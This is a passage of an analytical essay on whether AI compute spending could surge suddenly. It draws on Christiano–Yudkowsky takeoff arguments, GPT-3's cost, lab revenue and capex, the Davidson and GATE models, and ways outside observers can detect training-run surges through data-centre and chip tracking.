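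Christiano accepts that jumps happen in neglected fields. He attributes AlphaGo's jump to the fact that individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory took up the problem. He still puts the jump at only a few years of progress, similar to the 2.3 years by which AlphaGo Zero's training compute was ahead of trend, although he was talking about playing strength.

### How investors missed a bargain in 2020

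The history of GPT-3 counts somewhat against the claim that someone is already making every profitable investment. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that the model had cost only about $5 million to train. Budgets of $10 million to $100 million would have paid for models several times larger, even without cheaper chips.

Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the chips, the money and the staff, but Gwern thought they were not convinced that making models larger would work. Google Brain concentrated on research it could soon use in products, while DeepMind expected to have to invent the parts of intelligence one at a time. Five months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, no other laboratory had published a model of the same general type with more than a tenth as many parameters.

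*Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post from the same year, compared GPT-3's cost with the budgets of the largest technology companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capex. A model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would have cost $1 billion, or about 1 per cent of the three companies' combined annual spending, and the post predicted projects of that size within months.

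*Are we in an AI overhang?* greatly underestimated how hard it would be to convince the people who controlled those budgets, as its author admitted nine months later. OpenAI took almost three years to approach that scale with GPT-4. Training it cost only about $40 million, which made it an even better bargain than the post had assumed.

Investors' doubts were understandable at the time. Gwern knew of nobody who had made quantitative predictions of GPT-3's abilities. According to Gwern's 2022 retrospective, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, many researchers at first saw the model as a waste of money that brought only modest gains on standard tests. DeepMind and Google Brain moved heavily towards larger models within about two years, but the big hyperscalers' total capex did not rise until 2024.

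Investors can therefore overlook something valuable for years. They are unlikely to overlook compute again, now that companies spend nearly $1 trillion a year on it, but they can still misjudge how much to buy. At the start of 2026, analysts' forecasts of that year's AI capex were too low by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size could lead to a surge, though a much smaller one than GPT-3's small budget had left room for.

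### Revenue came first, but in jumps

Yudkowsky doubted that weaker systems would earn enough to give investors a clear signal. Regulation limits what a company can sell in medicine, housing and aviation, so an AI could be very capable without making much money. Competition can also keep prices low, so that developers earn much less than their systems are worth to customers. He expected any jump in AI income to be in a lightly regulated business such as programming tools.

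Christiano expected smoother growth. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, would quickly reach less than $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually. If it started at $10 million, annual revenue would reach $320 million after five years.

Revenue did come first, and there was far more of it. Christiano was right that revenue from weaker systems would pay for stronger ones. But by May 2026 the revenue of Anthropic, whose models are popular with programmers, was running at more than five times its level six months earlier. That figure covers the whole company rather than one coding tool, but the rise is closer to the jumps Yudkowsky had in mind.

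Anthropic's compute spending then more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. A sudden rise in a developer's revenue can therefore give a few months' warning that its spending is about to rise too.

### High spending leaves room for smaller surprises

In 2021 Christiano estimated that spending on AI research and development was roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions. He also expected the valuations of AI companies to soar and a rush for chips to drive up the price of everything needed to make them. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his own view.

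Much of Christiano's picture had come true by late 2026, including the valuations, the rush for chips and the rising prices. But AI revenue was still well short of trillions, and most of the spending was capital expenditure, which is not the same as research spending.

Christiano also said that a jump in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. No such jump has happened. Even during the investment wave, capital spending at the four largest hyperscalers never rose by as much as 80 per cent in a year.

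Yudkowsky's better objection is that the decisive invention may account for very little of the total spending. The Wright brothers' aircraft and the first nuclear reactor cost almost nothing compared with what the world was spending on transport and weapons. In AI, someone could spend $1 billion on compute for the key method before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even if the industry was spending trillions.

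High total spending on AI makes a tenfold surge in the total unlikely, but it doesn't prevent a tenfold surge in one use of the money. Reasoning training is a mild example. Large companies were already spending billions on AI when reasoning training took off, but post-training had used so little compute until then that developers could multiply the amount many times over without raising their total budgets by much.

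Gradual spending also doesn't guarantee gradual effects. Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one more on average, but grows rapidly if it produces slightly more. If AI research has a similar threshold, an ordinary year's increase in compute could cross it.

### Shocks that change minds quickly

Christiano's argument also assumes that people learn the value of AI gradually. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how clear signs of success could set off a crash programme, in which a government or a large company suddenly puts far more money and people into a project. An impressive demonstration, a rival's lead or a war could set one off.

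In 2020, Gwern asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States into a space race. Gwern thought it unlikely, and was right for two years. ChatGPT then had this effect, though it was a weaker demonstration than would presumably be needed to set off a crash programme. But even Google, whose search business ChatGPT threatened, took more than a year to noticeably speed up its capital spending.

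War changes budgets more than competition does, and few people in 1939 would have forecast how fast US military spending was about to rise. But even if a war came as a surprise, everyone would see it, so rivals would at least know to look for a spending surge.

A restriction that suddenly ends could have a similar effect. Christiano thinks a fast takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start. Similarly, if developers kept training runs at one size for two years and then caught up with the old trend of 4x a year, the next run would be 16 times larger than the last. That run would not count as a compute jump by the definition used here, but it would still surprise anyone who had come to regard the pause as normal.

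### Two models of how investors respond

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studied takeoff for Open Philanthropy, based his forecasts on a model in which investment grows faster once enough important companies and governments "wake up" to what AI could do. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model combines Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the compute that advanced AI will need with economic models of automation.

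If spending grows by a factor *a* each year before the wake-up and by a factor *b* each year after it, then *t* years later:

**spending compared with the old trend = (b / a)ᵗ**

Developers' 2026 budgets provide realistic growth rates for an example, though Davidson did not use these rates. If growth rises from 3x to 5x a year, spending is 1.7 times the old trend after one year and ten times the trend after four and a half years. Observers would have time to notice a wake-up of this kind. The wave after ChatGPT was more abrupt, with spending on Nvidia's chips shooting up in 2023 and then growing more slowly.

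Davidson estimates that AI will need about 10,000 times more effective compute to go from doing a fifth of all cognitive tasks to doing all of them, and that this will probably take about three years. That means average growth of about 22x a year, while at 12x, the rate used above for ordinary progress, it would take 3.7 years. Growth is already fairly close to the rate in his central forecast, which suggests that much of the wake-up has happened. His forecast also includes AI speeding up its own development, so investors don't have to make up the whole difference.

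Davidson assumes how investors will respond instead of deriving it from the profits they expect, which he calls a significant weakness. Developers might capture so little of AI's value that they could never raise much more than $5 billion for a training run, even after many people had recognized AI's economic potential. Grok 4's training cost about a tenth of that.

Epoch AI later built a model, GATE, to fill this gap. According to *Announcing GATE*, the questions it addresses include how much investment AI will attract and when. In the model, investment depends on what automation would be worth, but *GATE* (2025) also includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to build quickly than slowly.

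Adjustment costs spread a surge out over time. Suppose the cost of adding capacity in a given year equals the square of the number of units added that year. Adding ten units in one year then costs 100, while adding five units in each of two years costs 50 in total. Even an investor who learned overnight that AI was worth far more than expected would have a reason to spread the purchase over several years, unless being first was worth the extra cost.

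GATE suggests that the possible gains are far larger than current spending. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a version of the model with three additions that slow growth, one of which makes investors unsure how much work AI will be able to automate. In that version, the world economy still grows 12 per cent a year once AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks. World output is a little over $100 trillion, so 12 per cent growth would produce over $9 trillion more output in the first year than the usual 3 per cent, about nine times AI capex in 2026.

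Anyone who expected this soon and expected to keep much of the gain should want to invest far more than companies do now. Investors may doubt that it will happen, expect it much later, or think others will get most of the benefit. A convincing demonstration could remove some of those doubts at once. GATE's results suggest that willingness to pay could rise a lot, but they are weaker evidence that it will, because they depend on strong assumptions about automation.

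### New data centres are hard to hide

A surge that needs new buildings gives the most warning. Developers apply for permits, clear land and connect power before they install any chips, and Epoch AI uses permits and satellite images to follow the work. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

The notice can be much shorter than that. In Epoch AI's site records, the time between the first entry without chips and the first entry with them varies widely:

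| Site | First entry without chips | First entry with chips | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Midlothian | October 2024 | April 2026 | 18 months |
| Fluidstack, Lake Mariner | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | September 2025 | April 2026 | 7 months |
| Meta, Prometheus | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months |

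Construction may have been visible before the first entry, so these times are closer to a minimum. A site also takes longer to reach its planned size. Meta's Hyperion first appears in December 2024 and should reach that point in January 2028, more than three years later.

A developer that spent $500 billion on data centres would need 10 to 13 gigawatts of capacity, about ten times that of a very large site in 2026. It could hardly build that much unnoticed, but it could hide who the capacity was for. In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids to open in November with about a million H100-equivalents, but had no owner or user listed for it in its records.

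Public tracking also misses more than half of the world's AI compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites in its data centre explorer held 44 per cent of the global total. If the world's stock has tripled each year since the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents were running elsewhere. Most are probably in ordinary cloud data centres that nobody is trying to hide, but a surge spread over many such sites would be harder to spot than one concentrated on a single giant campus.

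### Existing chips can change jobs quietly

Moving chips from one job to another needs no land, permits or deliveries. A developer could probably do it within weeks, and satellite images would show nothing new. Epoch AI's records give Colossus 1 the same capacity, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, in November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, although by May SpaceX had agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic. Epoch AI's table now lists Anthropic as the user even for 2024, when xAI was using the site itself, so anyone using the table to reconstruct past training runs would credit the chips to the wrong company.

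Outsiders learned about that deal because it involved two companies, one of which had to file reports for investors. A developer that moves its own chips from serving customers to training has no such duty. Many chips could also change hands. Epoch AI estimates that more than half of the world's AI compute was probably outside the leading developers at the end of 2025.

A developer could quietly make a large jump in training compute by giving one run a larger share of its chips and training for longer. Together, these changes could increase compute by up to the 4.5x calculated earlier, which is more than the extra chips from a tenfold budget would add in the first year. The run would still take months, so there would be time to react if somebody noticed it or an employee disclosed it.

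### What to watch for, and what can mislead

Each route has its own signs, and no single sign is reliable. The notice periods below are rough judgements of the time from the first visible sign to the start of a larger training run.

| Route | Likely notice | Signs | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres | 4 months to 2 years | Permits, power equipment, bond sales, purchase commitments | Capacity for cloud customers, or a project that stalls |
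| Chips rented from others | Weeks to months | Higher short-term rents, suppliers' filings, large customers losing capacity | More use of AI products, or a shortage of memory |
| A developer's own chips | Weeks or none | Tighter limits for customers, delayed products, cancelled experiments | A popular new product, or technical trouble |
| A government project | Months, unless it is secret | Emergency budgets, priority orders, researchers who stop publishing | Announcements without money, or commercial secrecy |

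Data center buildings cause false alarms because some stay empty for a long time. By early 2026 Epoch AI was tracking six planned US sites under OpenAI's Stargate name, from New Mexico to Michigan, that had no chips yet. An observer who counted their planned capacity as installed would have wrongly concluded that a surge had happened. Orders for chips, memory and cooling equipment are better evidence that a site will open soon.

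Mistakes in the data can also look like growth. Epoch AI's table contains an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same figures as Google's Omaha site, so adding up all the rows counts that site twice.

A company's capex can also rise because prices do. If memory becomes more expensive, for example, capex goes up even if the company buys no more chips than planned. Comparing capex with chip shipments and electricity use helps to distinguish higher prices from larger purchases. Compute rental prices are also ambiguous, because growing demand from users raises them just as a large training run would. A stronger sign of a large training run would be a developer renting more capacity at high prices while cutting what its customers can use.

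Scientists' silence was a real clue that an atomic bomb might be in development. Gwern recalls that *Scientific American* ran an article in 1940 titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", after scientists had worried the public by no longer discussing the subject. Britain had already begun work on a bomb. Silence from AI developers is a weaker clue to a spending surge, because the leading ones stopped publishing the size of their training runs for commercial reasons.
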